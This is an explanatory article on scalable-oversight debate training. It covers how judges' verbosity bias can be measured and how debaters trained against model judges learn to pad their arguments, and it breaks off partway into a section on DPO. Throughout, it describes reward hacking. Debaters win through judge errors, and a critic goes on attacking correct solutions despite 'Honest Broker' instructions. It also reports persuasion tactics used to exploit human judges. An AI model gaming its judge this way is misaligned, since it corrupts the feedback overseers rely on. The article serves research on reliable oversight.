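# Length and verbosity exploitation by AI debaters trained against model judges

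## How debate training works and where length enters

In debate training, two language models, called debaters, argue before a third, the judge. Each debater earns reward to the extent that the judge sides with it. The method is part of scalable oversight, a branch of AI safety research that studies how a weak supervisor, human or machine, can give accurate feedback to a stronger system.

A debater's reward depends on the verdict, so training strengthens whatever moves the verdict, whether or not it bears on the truth. Length can be one such thing. Some judges prefer the longer of two texts even when the extra words bring no added merit, a tendency that goes by the name of verbosity bias. Length exploitation is a debater's learned habit of writing more because the judge rewards length itself. It is one form of judge hacking, which means winning through the judge's errors instead of by being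 right. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, met the problem at Google DeepMind, where in preliminary runs one debater's turns grew much longer and it won almost every debate. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts supply the reward.)

### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) to address the limits of human feedback. People can teach a machine some tasks by demonstration. For other tasks, they can't do the work themselves but can tell a good attempt from a bad one. On harder tasks they can't do even that, because an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for an unaided reader to find. In debate, a second system looks for the flaw, the first replies, and they continue until the dispute comes down to a point that a human can settle.

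In the simplest version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information, so the game is zero-sum. The paper illustrates this with a question about where to go on vacation, to which Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. They argue only about the passport and don't list other considerations such as beaches, weather and air fares.

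Debate training depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, a true position is easier to defend than a false one, and debaters that train to win should end up honest. Specifically, Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters would be honest at every Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player can do better by changing its strategy alone. They treated the claim as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting. Soon afterwards, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, asked whether it holds where statements are not easy to fact-check, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters surpass them at persuasion and deception.

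Irving and colleagues designed debate to be brief. They argued that long arguments are usually long because they branch into many points, each with its own sub-points. A debate follows only the branch the two sides contest most, and a debater can win by exposing a flaw in just one of its opponent's arguments. Short statements were also meant to make debate safer. They thought one short sentence was unlikely to manipulate a human judge, and if manipulation took many sentences, the opponent would have a chance to point it out.

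The theoretical case for debate compares it with classes of computational problems. A judge with limited computing time that checks one finished argument can settle problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and also covers perfect play in many board games. But this model assumes that the judge, though limited, never makes errors, so it doesn't cover a judge with a verbosity bias.

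The paper's one experiment also avoided the problem, because each statement was a single pixel and neither side could say more than the other. Two programs disagreed about which handwritten digit an image showed, and they took turns revealing pixels to a classifier that saw only those pixels. With six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the pixels and had to commit to their answers in advance, the honest side won 88.9% of the time.

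### One step of training

Debate training is meant for tasks that have no answer key. When a program can check the answer, as with many mathematics problems, developers can reward correctness directly, without a judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which shares the paper's title, lists writing quality, open-ended research and the maintainability of code as cases where no such check exists. Human graders are too slow for many of these, since a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, so another model has to be the judge. The DeepMind team still ran its experiments on competition-style mathematics so that it could keep the answer key out of training and use it to measure how often the judge was wrong.

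In that setup, each training step gives a problem to the proposer, Alice, who reasons in private and then writes a solution ending in a final answer. The critic, Bob, reads the problem and the solution, also reasons in private, and writes a critique. The judge reads the problem, solution and critique and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently, because a language model can give different verdicts on the same text. Alice's reward, r, is the share of votes in her favor, and Bob's is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

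Before any penalties for breaking format or length rules, the two rewards add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum. Subtracting a half from each reward would make it zero-sum without changing what either player should do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) uses the same payoffs in its theory, where the first player's expected payoff is the probability that the judge accepts and the second player's is 1 minus that probability. Eight votes give a rough estimate of the probability that the judge accepts. They also make the reward sensitive to small effects, since a critique that tips just one of the eight verdicts raises Bob's reward by 0.125.

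After the votes, the training program updates the model. For each problem, it picks one turn at random, either the solution or the critique, and has the model write several alternative versions from the same starting point. Each version goes to the judge and receives its own reward, and the algorithm adjusts the model so that higher-scoring versions become more likely. Alice and Bob are one model with two sets of instructions, an arrangement known as self-play, so both roles change the same network. The judge, a smaller and weaker model, stays frozen, so any errors it makes at the start of training remain for the debaters to find at any later point.

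Bob's reward rises whenever the judge rejects the solution, even when the solution is right. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tried instructing him to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct work, but he learned to attack it anyway. Brown-Cohen and Kenton find this acceptable and compare Bob to a highly motivated defence attorney. They keep only Alice's first answer once training is over, so Bob's behaviour matters mainly through its effect on her reward. If he found a way to win every debate, for example by writing at enormous length, Alice would receive a reward near 0 for right and wrong solutions alike, and the reward would no longer favour right solutions.

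### Assigned sides and consultancy

Many earlier experiments gave the debaters opposite answers to defend. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used reading-comprehension questions and assigned the right answer to one debater and a wrong answer to the other. The debaters could read the story, but the judge had to rely on their arguments and the passages they quoted. The debate ran for three rounds. In each round, both debaters wrote at the same time and could see each other's arguments from earlier rounds. A debater's win rate was the share of questions on which the judge picked its answer, averaged over both assignments because some answers are easier to defend than others.

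Under this arrangement, one debater always has to argue for the wrong answer. The 2018 proposal avoided this by letting both debaters choose their positions. Proposer-critic training falls in between, because Alice picks her answer and Bob has to oppose it.

In consultancy, a single expert argues to the judge without an opponent. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used it as their baseline in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, with the expert arguing for the correct answer half the time and for a wrong one otherwise. In a variant called open consultancy, the model argues for whichever answer it believes. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that such a consultant convinced judges equally whether its answer was right or wrong, so training a model on those verdicts would risk reinforcing its mistakes. When the model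 faced an opponent, judges caught wrong choices much more often but were somewhat less accurate when the choice was right. The single-player baseline in the DeepMind study, which trains Alice on the judge's score with no Bob, closely resembles open consultancy.

Adding an opponent does not always improve verdicts, however. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy on code and logic tasks and found a significant gain in three of five pairings of debater and judge. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the critique as a set of claims to check. In the other two pairings, the judge treated the critique more as testimony and checked less after receiving it. Such a judge would seem especially easy to sway with length alone.

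The choice of arrangement also affects what a comparison of lengths can show. Two debaters with assigned sides write the same kind of text, so their word counts can be compared directly. A solution and a critique do different jobs, so there is no natural ratio between their lengths. A consultant has no opponent, but it can still write at greater length. Khan and colleagues saw that this could distort their comparison of debate and consultancy, so they allowed consultants 300 words per turn and each debater 150, which capped the transcript at 900 words under either protocol.

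### Three things that "length" can mean

The length that matters most here is the word count of a debater's visible turn, the part of its output that the judge and the opponent read, because a judge can favour long arguments only if it sees them.

The length of a debater's hidden reasoning is separate from the length of its visible turn. In all the recent experiments, debaters could think in a private section before writing that turn, and the DeepMind team limited Bob's visible words but not his private reasoning. More private reasoning may well produce a better argument, for instance by letting the critic recompute an answer, but its length cannot sway the judge directly because the judge does not see it.

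Debates also vary in their number of turns. A solution and a critique make two turns, and a rebuttal by Alice adds a third. Extra turns add words to the transcript, but they also give one side a chance to reply and change who speaks last, so the effect of adding turns is weak evidence about the effect of adding words. Findings on turns are mixed. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues cut debates from three rounds to one and saw no significant change in the judge's accuracy. Khan and colleagues found that a weak judge did much worse after the second round, while a strong judge's performance held steady. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, the only ones of the three groups to train their debaters by reinforcement learning, found that a rebuttal helped when they had deliberately weakened the judge and made no difference otherwise.

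### Evidence and padding

More words in a visible turn are not a fault in themselves. An invented example shows the difference. Asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or by 3, a proposer adds the 50 multiples of 2 to the 33 multiples of 3 and answers 83. One critic writes:

> The answer 83 is wrong because adding 50 and 33 counts the numbers that are multiples of both 2 and 3 twice. These are the 16 multiples of 6 from 6 to 96, so the correct total is 67.

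Another critic writes:

> The answer 83 is wrong, because adding 50 and 33 counts some numbers twice. This is a grave and fundamental error, and it undermines the entire solution. No careful reader could accept reasoning with so serious a flaw, and a solution that fails at so basic a step deserves no credit.

Both critiques open with the same sentence and are 51 words long. In the first, the other 37 words give the judge details to check: an example of a number counted twice, the size of the overlap and the corrected total. In the second, they are padding that repeats that there is an error and insists that it is serious. A judge would be right to find the first critique more convincing than the opening sentence alone. If it also found the second more convincing than that sentence, it would be showing verbosity bias, or perhaps a bias toward emphatic language, which is hard to separate from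 verbosity bias.

Real transcripts are harder to sort. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues print two similar critiques, each under 100 words, in which the critic claims to have found a "single, outcome-changing error". In one, the critic correctly observes that Alice's minimum depends on a value that the quantities in the problem can never reach, and the judge rules against her. In the other, the critic claims that a correct solution contradicts itself over a special case, and the judge works through the algebra and rejects the claim. Word count doesn't distinguish the valid critique from the invalid one, or show whether a critic that doubles its length has added any substance.

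Three questions about any debate training run need separate evidence: whether the judge favours the longer argument when the content is no better, whether debaters write more as training goes on, and whether writing more wins debates. A judge can have a bias that no debater learns to exploit, and critiques can get longer because critics find more errors. Win rates are also hard to interpret in self-play. The opponent is learning at the same time, so win rates can stay flat while both sides change how they write.

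## How far judges favour the longer argument

A debater can exploit length only if its judge rewards length. Researchers have to separate length from content to test for this. They have used several experimental designs, and the same judge can look biased under one and neutral under another.

### Ways to measure the preference

The most direct test uses expansion pairs, which match a response with a padded version that has more words but no new facts. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) built 50 of these pairs and scored each judge by the share in which it chose the longer text minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. A judge that picks the longer text 30 times, picks the shorter one 10 times and declares 10 ties would score 0.60 − 0.20 = +0.40, on a scale from −1 to +1.

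This test works only if the padding adds nothing, and usually another model writes the padding. If that model adds a useful explanation, a judge can prefer the longer text for a good reason. If it writes tedious filler, a judge that is unaffected by length alone can still score below zero because it penalises filler. The model can also fail to lengthen the response, and in 16 of Soumik's 50 pairs it produced something shorter than the original. Soumik kept those pairs and scored them by actual length, so the original counted as the longer text.

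A variant starts from two different answers and pads one of them. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, used maths and science questions, each with two correct answers, one clearer than the other. An existing benchmark, CALM, pads only the less clear answer. It detects judges that reward padding but misses judges that punish it, because they give a wrong verdict only when the better answer is padded. Lukassen and colleagues therefore ran 500 comparisons with the clearer answer padded and 500 with the less clear one padded. Judges sometimes change their verdict even when the prompt is the same, so the researchers also sent every original prompt twice and subtracted that rate of change from the rate with padding. If padding flipped 12% of verdicts and repetition flipped 4%, the excess would be 8 percentage points. The design shows whether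 padding causes wrong verdicts, which is what matters for a training reward, but it can miss a mild preference if one answer is so much better that padding doesn't change the verdict.

In truncation pairs, the longer text is the better one. Soumik took 25 thorough answers, averaging 485 words, and cut each to about 40% of its length at a sentence boundary. A good judge should choose the complete version, but a judge that always picks the longer text would too, so high accuracy here is not evidence against verbosity bias. It does rule out a judge that ignores both length and completeness, or one that always prefers the shorter text. It also helps in interpreting the expansion scores, because a judge that ignores padding but still chooses complete answers is probably responding to content.

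Researchers can also test for length bias without rewriting responses, by using pairs that people rated equal. In *AudioJudge* (2025), every audio model significantly favoured the longer of two spoken responses with equal human ratings. These pairs are more natural than padded ones, but a tie is a coarse rating, so the longer response may be slightly better in a way the ratings missed. The raters may also have a bias of their own. The models' bias didn't change the ranking of the speech systems, partly because ties made up only about 20% of the data and partly because no system benefited from it more than the others. Neither reason would hold in debate training, where the debater that writes more would benefit every time.

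Two other measures use ordinary pairs of answers. One is the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines the other, for judges of answers about images, as a judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer minus its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. Both are easy to compute on existing data, but neither holds content fixed, so anything else that correlates with length can raise or lower the result.

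### Word limits inside a debate

The first clear finding from debates themselves came from Khan and colleagues, whose judges had to decide questions about a story they could not read. They expressed each debater's skill as an Elo rating, a number from chess that predicts how often one player beats another. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win a share of debates equal to

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

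Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 100 points gives about 64%.

Khan and colleagues tested for verbosity bias by running a tournament over 291 questions between three copies of Claude 2.1 and three of GPT-4-Turbo, which were told to write arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words. GPT-4-Turbo was also the judge. Ratings rose notably with word count, and the researchers concluded that the judge preferred longer arguments to shorter, more truthful ones. The debaters followed the word targets only loosely, and Claude sometimes wrote 70 words more than instructed.

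In this tournament, a debater could win more by writing more, but this doesn't show that the judge was wrong to side with it. A debater with 300 words has room for more quotations from the story, and quotations were the judge's only direct evidence. They were also useful, since judges in a separate test were much more accurate when debaters could present only quotations than when they could add their own arguments. Some of the rise in Elo may therefore come from better evidence, and the experiment can't separate that part from verbosity bias.

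Khan and colleagues had already faced the same uncertainty when they tried to improve debaters with critique-and-refinement. In this method, a debater drafts an argument, another model criticises the draft, and the debater rewrites it. The rewritten arguments won more often than the baseline, but they were also much longer, because the debater tended to answer criticism by adding text. The researchers could not tell whether the method produced stronger arguments or just wordier ones.

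Their later results suggest that length accounted for at least part of the gain from critiques. Once they began discarding arguments outside a range of 70 to 150 words, GPT-4-Turbo with critiques beat its plain version in only 50.4% of debates judged by GPT-4-Turbo, and the figure for Claude 2.1 was 54.4%. Length may have contributed even to these small leads, since debaters that used critiques still tended to write more words within the permitted range. Best-of-N, which generates several arguments and keeps the one a model judge rates highest, helped more. With sixteen samples, GPT-4-Turbo was rated well above its plain version.

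### Differences between judges and between prompts

Between April and June 2025, Soumik compared five judges from four developers, all later than GPT-4-Turbo, which dates from late 2023. In the expansion pairs, the original response averaged 64 words and the expanded one 178. The table shows each judge's preference for the longer text under three prompts, then its accuracy on truncation pairs under the plain prompt.

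| Judge | Plain prompt | Reasoning first | Reasoning, scoring criteria and swapped order | Accuracy on truncation pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 1.00 |

Under the plain prompt, Llama and the two Gemini models favoured the longer text, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude leaned toward the shorter text. All five did well on truncation pairs, so even the judges that favoured padding could recognise a complete answer. Soumik concludes that verbosity bias varies by model family and that anyone using a model judge should test that judge.

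With only 50 pairs, chance could well explain the smaller differences. Claude's −0.12 means that it chose the shorter text six more times than the longer one, and GPT-4o's −0.04 means that it did so two more times. Chance is a much less likely explanation for Llama's margin of 22 pairs or Gemini 2.5 Pro's margin of 20.

The change between prompts matters more for debate, because judges in debate experiments commonly reason before they decide. When the judges had to reason step by step before their verdict, all five scores were positive, and GPT-4o went from neutral to a preference about as strong as Gemini Flash's under the plain prompt. Soumik suggests that the more elaborate prompts may lead judges to see the longer answer as more thorough. The plain-prompt scores may therefore understate the problem in debate. Because the prompt can move a model from neutral to favouring length, knowing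 which model is judging is not enough to predict its bias.

Formatting had a larger effect than length on most of these judges. Four of the five strongly preferred markdown (a simple notation for headings, lists and bold type) to plain prose with the same content, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. The preference was especially strong for mathematics, where Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the formatted version every time. Longer answers often have more headings and lists, so researchers can mistake one preference for the other if they let formatting vary along with length. A debater facing Claude might gain a good deal from bullet points but little from extra words under the plain prompt.

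### Accuracy at different lengths

Length can also affect how well a judge evaluates an argument, whether or not the judge prefers longer ones. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) had four language models rank the arguments in 19 online debates from strongest to weakest. They compared these rankings with those from QuAD, a formal method that raises an argument's score when other arguments support it and lowers it when they attack it, with stronger arguments counting for more. The models saw only a numbered list of arguments and had to work out which supported or attacked which.

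The researchers then divided the arguments into four groups by length and measured the rank correlation with QuAD in each, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. With a plain prompt, the correlation was 0.42 for the shortest group, 0.26 and 0.11 for the next two, and 0.24 for the longest. A prompt with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation to between 0.63 and 0.69 in all four groups.

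Sanayei and colleagues call the first pattern a length bias, but it differs from verbosity bias. They measured how well the models ordered arguments of similar length, and a low correlation doesn't show whether the models rated long arguments too high or too low. A judge could also order the arguments perfectly within every length group and still place all the long ones above all the short ones. Prompting the models to reason first made accuracy more even across lengths in this study, but in the tests of expansion pairs it strengthened most judges' preference for the longer text.

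Judges' lower accuracy on long arguments could still give some debaters a reason to write more. A debater with a weak case loses most debates before an accurate judge, but it would win about half if the verdicts were random. It could therefore gain from text that only makes the judge less reliable. Unlike a preference for length, which would help either side, a less reliable judge would help only the weaker one.

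Khan and colleagues tested human judges on debates with arguments of 80 to 110 words and on debates with arguments of 300 to 350 words. Both debaters in each debate had the same word limits, so the trial measured how length affected accuracy, not whether judges favoured the longer argument. Across all their trials with GPT-4 debaters, human judges were right in 86% to 92% of debates where judges could not ask questions, which leaves little room for a large effect of length. Over half of the judges who answered a survey said longer arguments were easier to judge.

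### Human judges and a wordier opponent

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested human preference more directly. The researchers had language models write 68 debates about four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each story had one ordinary debate and 16 altered ones, in which one side used a tactic meant to exploit a weakness in human judgment. The tactics were verbosity, jargon, logical fallacies and anchoring, which relies on people giving too much weight to what they hear first. The two sides used each tactic equally often, so the researchers could separate the tactic's effect from the advantage of being right.

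After exclusions, 369 people each read one debate and named a suspect. Taken together, the four tactics shifted choices toward the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2. Verbosity had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points, which would give the wordier side about 61% of the verdicts in an otherwise even contest. But its interval ran from −0.8 to 22.3, and its p-value rose from .052 to .209 after a correction for testing four tactics. The plan assigned only five people to each altered debate, or 80 to the 16 verbose ones, so the verbosity estimate rests on a small share of the participants. The study gives good evidence that such tactics work in general, but only suggestive evidence that verbosity does.

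The researchers also gave the verbose side an extra supporting reason, whereas for the other tactics they mostly changed the style or order of the material. Participants who chose the verbose side may have been convinced by the extra reason. A real debater might use more space the same way, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of padding.

The way Liu and colleagues selected the debates also complicates the result. They showed each altered debate to six language models and kept it only if at least one model moved toward the side using the tactic and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The human result therefore applies to wordy arguments that had already swayed a model judge, and an average wordy argument might have less effect. But debate training also favours arguments that sway the judge, so the selected sample may be more relevant. The debaters used the tactics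 because their prompts told them to, and the researchers did not examine whether debaters would learn them through training.

Recognising the tactic seemed to help participants resist it. The 88 participants (30%) who correctly identified which side was using a tactic chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. This is a correlation across all four tactics, and people who notice a tactic may simply be more careful readers.

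### Judges of 2026

Newer judges may favour longer answers less. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models as judges in March and April 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that human experts had already compared. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011, so length differences explained at most about 0.01% of the variation in verdicts. They conclude that verbosity bias is much smaller than studies from 2023 found.

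Norman and colleagues' 21 judges include Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the three that clearly favoured the longer text in Soumik's expansion pairs. In Norman and colleagues' test, however, their correlations were 0.0011, 0.0025 and 0.0009. The two results are compatible because the tests measure different things. In ordinary answers, extra length may bring useful detail, repetition or new mistakes, and these can hide a preference for length. Norman and colleagues also used only one set of judging instructions, and the expansion scores show how much instructions can matter.

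Reward models, which give each response a numerical score instead of a written verdict, differ in whether they favour longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on school-level maths problems in which the correct solution was either concise or verbose. DeBERTa chose correctly 49.5% of the time when the correct solution was concise and 83.7% when it was verbose. The other four were more accurate when it was concise. The most extreme of these, a Llama-based model from AllenAI, chose correctly 81.2% of the time with concise correct solutions and 56.2% with verbose ones. A debater that learned to write longer arguments for DeBERTa would probably do worse with the AllenAI model as judge.

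The kind of extra text also matters. Lukassen and colleagues compared language-model judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, with typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing text. Across twelve bias tests, two of them on padding, the typed decision models were more biased than the 2026 language models. They were most sensitive to emotional tone. When the better answer was rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. With such a judge, emotional padding might therefore hurt a debater even when neutral padding would not. Typed decision models cost 37 times less to run than the language-model judges, so they could be attractive for training runs that need several verdicts on every debate.

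Verbosity bias is common but not universal, and its size and even its direction depend on the judge, its instructions and the kind of text that makes an argument longer. A developer would need to test the exact judge and prompt that will supply the reward, preferably on debate transcripts. The 2026 comparisons of model judges all used answers to questions instead. A near-zero correlation on ordinary answers is also weak reassurance because nobody wrote those answers to persuade that particular judge, as a debater in training would.

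## How training turns a preference for length into longer arguments

A judge's preference for longer text can be too slight to notice in any one verdict and still change how debaters write, because small advantages add up over many training steps.

### A simple model of the incentive

The model below is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that a debater wins with probability

P(win) = σ(q + βd),

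where q is how much better its argument is than its opponent's, d is how much longer it is, in hundreds of words, and β is the strength of the judge's preference for length. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability, and 0 gives 50%. The Elo formula has the same shape.

If two arguments are equally good (q = 0) and the judge has β = 0.4, writing 200 words more than the opponent raises a debater's win rate from 50% to σ(0.8), or about 69%. Extra words can also make up for a worse argument. A debater with q = −0.8 would win 31% of debates at equal length and 50% with 200 extra words.

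Much smaller differences are enough for training to work on. Suppose the debater samples four equally good versions of a turn, with 80, 100, 120 and 140 words, against an opponent who writes 110. Their chances of winning are 47%, 49%, 51% and 53%. A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), converts rewards into advantages:

A = (R − μ) / s.

Here R is the reward of one version, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Training makes versions with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. If each reward equalled the chance of winning, the four advantages would be −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Dividing by s means that a spread of six percentage points has the same effect as a spread of sixty.

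Real rewards are noisier than this. With eight votes per debate, chance alone gives the reward a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points, so the shortest version will often score highest. This noise is as likely to help short arguments as long ones, so it largely cancels over thousands of groups, while the effect of the judge's preference accumulates.

A preference for length is also easy to exploit, because a debater's turns vary in length from the first training step. A debater has to produce most other tricks by chance before training can reinforce them. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examined which weakness of a model judge a policy (the model in training) exploits first under GRPO. The first exploit depended on both how often the policy already produced a pattern and how often the judge accepted it. A measure that combined the two identified the first exploit in all 12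 main runs that had one, while the judge's error rate alone did so in 6.

### Padding races and one-sided growth

When two debaters write the same kind of text, each can copy the other's advantage. If the opponent also adds 200 words, d returns to 0 and the win rate to 50%, but both turns stay 200 words longer. If one debater then cut its 200 words alone, its win rate would fall to 31%. From any equal length, adding another 100 words raises a debater's win rate to about 60%, so both still have a reason to write more. The model sets no limit on this growth. In practice it might stop because the turns reach a maximum length, because very long arguments get worse, because the judge's preference levels off, or because a penalty outweighs the gain from extra words.

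Transcripts can therefore grow during self-play while the win rate stays flat, because the average win rate in a symmetric game between copies of one model is 50% however they play. To see whether the players were still learning, Kenton and colleagues also matched each one with opponents saved slightly earlier and slightly later in training. In the invented example, the wordier debater would beat its earlier self 69% of the time in such a match. That result wouldn't show whether the debater had become wordier or better, so researchers would need to publish word counts too.

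The proposer-critic game is less symmetric. The critic writes last, and in the two-turn version the proposer cannot reply. The proposer could learn to write longer solutions, but the problem largely determines how long a solution needs to be, and extra steps give the critic more to attack. A judge that favours long critiques may therefore help only the critic, as seems to have happened in DeepMind's preliminary runs.

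Suppose a critic wins 30% of debates with 100-word critiques, and β is again 0.4. If the proposer doesn't change, 600-word critiques would win 76% and 1,100-word critiques 96%. In this case, the problem does show up in the win rate. Each extra word also adds less as the win rate approaches 100%, which slows the growth in length, although dividing rewards by their spread reduces this effect.

### Choosing the best of ten

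Best-of-N selection shows how a preference for length competes with a preference for quality. Suppose that a judge scores each text as

score = quality + 0.5 × length,

with quality and length both in standard deviations from the average, normally distributed and unrelated to each other. A debater writes ten versions of its turn and keeps the one with the highest score.

The best of ten random draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the judge scored only quality, the chosen text would be that much better than average. The mixed score, which gives length a weight of 0.5, has a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 and a standard deviation of 1.12, so the winning score averages 1.54 × 1.12 = 1.72. Quality accounts for 1/1.25, or 80%, of the variance and the same share of the winning score, which is 1.38. The other 0.34 comes from length. Dividing it by the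 weight of 0.5 shows that the chosen text is on average about 0.69 standard deviations longer than the mean, or about 28 words with a standard deviation of 40 words.

The judge still selects mainly for quality and loses only about a tenth of the possible improvement. The chosen texts are both better and longer than average, even though length and quality were unrelated among the ten candidates. Someone who saw only the chosen texts could easily conclude that the extra words had made them better.

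A larger sample adds little length, since the best of 100 would be about 45 words longer than average. Training can add much more because it raises the average length and then selects again. If each round of best-of-ten selection started from the length reached in the previous round, with the same spread, five rounds would add about 138 words. Best-of-N tests on an untrained debater may therefore understate how much training would lengthen its arguments.

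Selection can also be much worse for quality than in this example. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small model write 16 programs for each coding problem and kept one that the same model accepted when acting as judge. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate rose from 0.20 with one program to 0.588 with 16. The share of chosen programs that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. Zhou attributes this to programs that look right, but does not single out length.

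### The precedent in training on human preferences

Researchers first studied this problem closely in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a language model is then trained to score well with the reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common form of reward hacking.

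Singhal, Xu and colleagues (*A Long Way to Go*, 2023) trained versions of Llama-7B, a small open model, on three sets of preferences: human ratings of answers to general questions, upvotes on technical answers, and artificial preferences between replies in a dialogue. To separate length from other improvements, they grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared rewards before and after training within each group. They also ran a second kind of training that ignored the reward model and rewarded answers only for being close to a target length, which they set above the starting average.

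| Preferences | Average tokens before and after RLHF | Share of reward gain left within length groups | Win rate over the starting model, RLHF | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Technical answers | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Dialogue | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On the general questions, nearly all of the rise in reward came from longer answers. The effect was smaller on the technical questions, which may be because those answers were already near the maximum length. Models trained on length alone won about as often as models trained on the learned reward.

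Other language models judged these comparisons and may have favoured length themselves, but length can't be the whole explanation. On the general questions, the length-only model's answers averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons. When Singhal and colleagues instead took the longest of eight answers from the starting model, those answers averaged 141 tokens but won only 48%. They suggest that a penalty for drifting from the starting model kept the length-only model from repeating itself and pushed it to be more descriptive. Without that penalty, its answers averaged 167 tokens and won 53%. A debater trained against a judge that favours length might likewise add real detail along with padding.

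The preference data only mildly favored length, with the longer answer preferred in 56% to 63% of pairs. The reward models exaggerated this bias, and the correlation between length and reward among answers to the same question was 0.55 to 0.72. Singhal and colleagues then balanced the technical data so that longer answers were preferred no more often than shorter ones. The new reward model had almost no correlation with length, and training on it gave answers of 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's. These beat the answers from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time. Balancing worked less well for the dialogue data, where the reward model's correlation with length was still 0.62.

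The 2023 models were weak by current standards, but later work found the same growth with better ones. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two of Alibaba's open Qwen3 models with GRPO and a modern reward model. On a set of difficult chat prompts, the larger model's answers grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens and its score rose from 77.2 to 90.6. The smaller model also improved on those prompts, but on a second benchmark its answers grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens while its score fell from 40.1 to 33.9.

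Output doesn't always grow this much, even with the same reward model. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) used it to train a Qwen3 model the same size as Li and colleagues' smaller one. Average output rose by only 11%, from 3,792 to 4,207 tokens. Their prompts and algorithm differed from Li and colleagues', and their token counts included hidden reasoning, which could mask a larger change in the visible answers. A developer therefore can't predict growth from the judge's preference alone.

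*MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the company MiniMax, describes a case closer to debate because the reward models were themselves generative language models. They preferred longer outputs regardless of the quality of the reasoning. Testing and correcting the reward models before training often failed to prevent the bias during training, so the developers monitored output length throughout and recalibrated the reward models when the policy began to exploit them.

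The judge in debate training usually stays frozen, which may make arguments grow even longer. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) compared two runs from the same starting model, one with a frozen reward and one whose reward kept learning to tell the policy's text from human experts' text. Average length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens with the frozen reward and from 553 to 648 with the updated one. The updated reward could adjust when the policy's answers became much longer than the experts', which a frozen judge cannot do.

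### Longer outputs without a biased judge

Debaters can also start to write more for reasons unrelated to the judge's taste. One lies in direct preference optimization (DPO), which some earlier debate experiments used. DPO takes pairs of texts, one preferred and one rejected, and adjusts the model directly, without a separate reward model. In effect, it gives each text an implicit reward,

r(y) = b × log[π(y) / π₀(y)],

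where π(y) is the probability that the model in training would write the text y, π₀(y) is the same probability for the starting model, and b is a constant. Training widens the gap between the rewards of the preferred and rejected texts.

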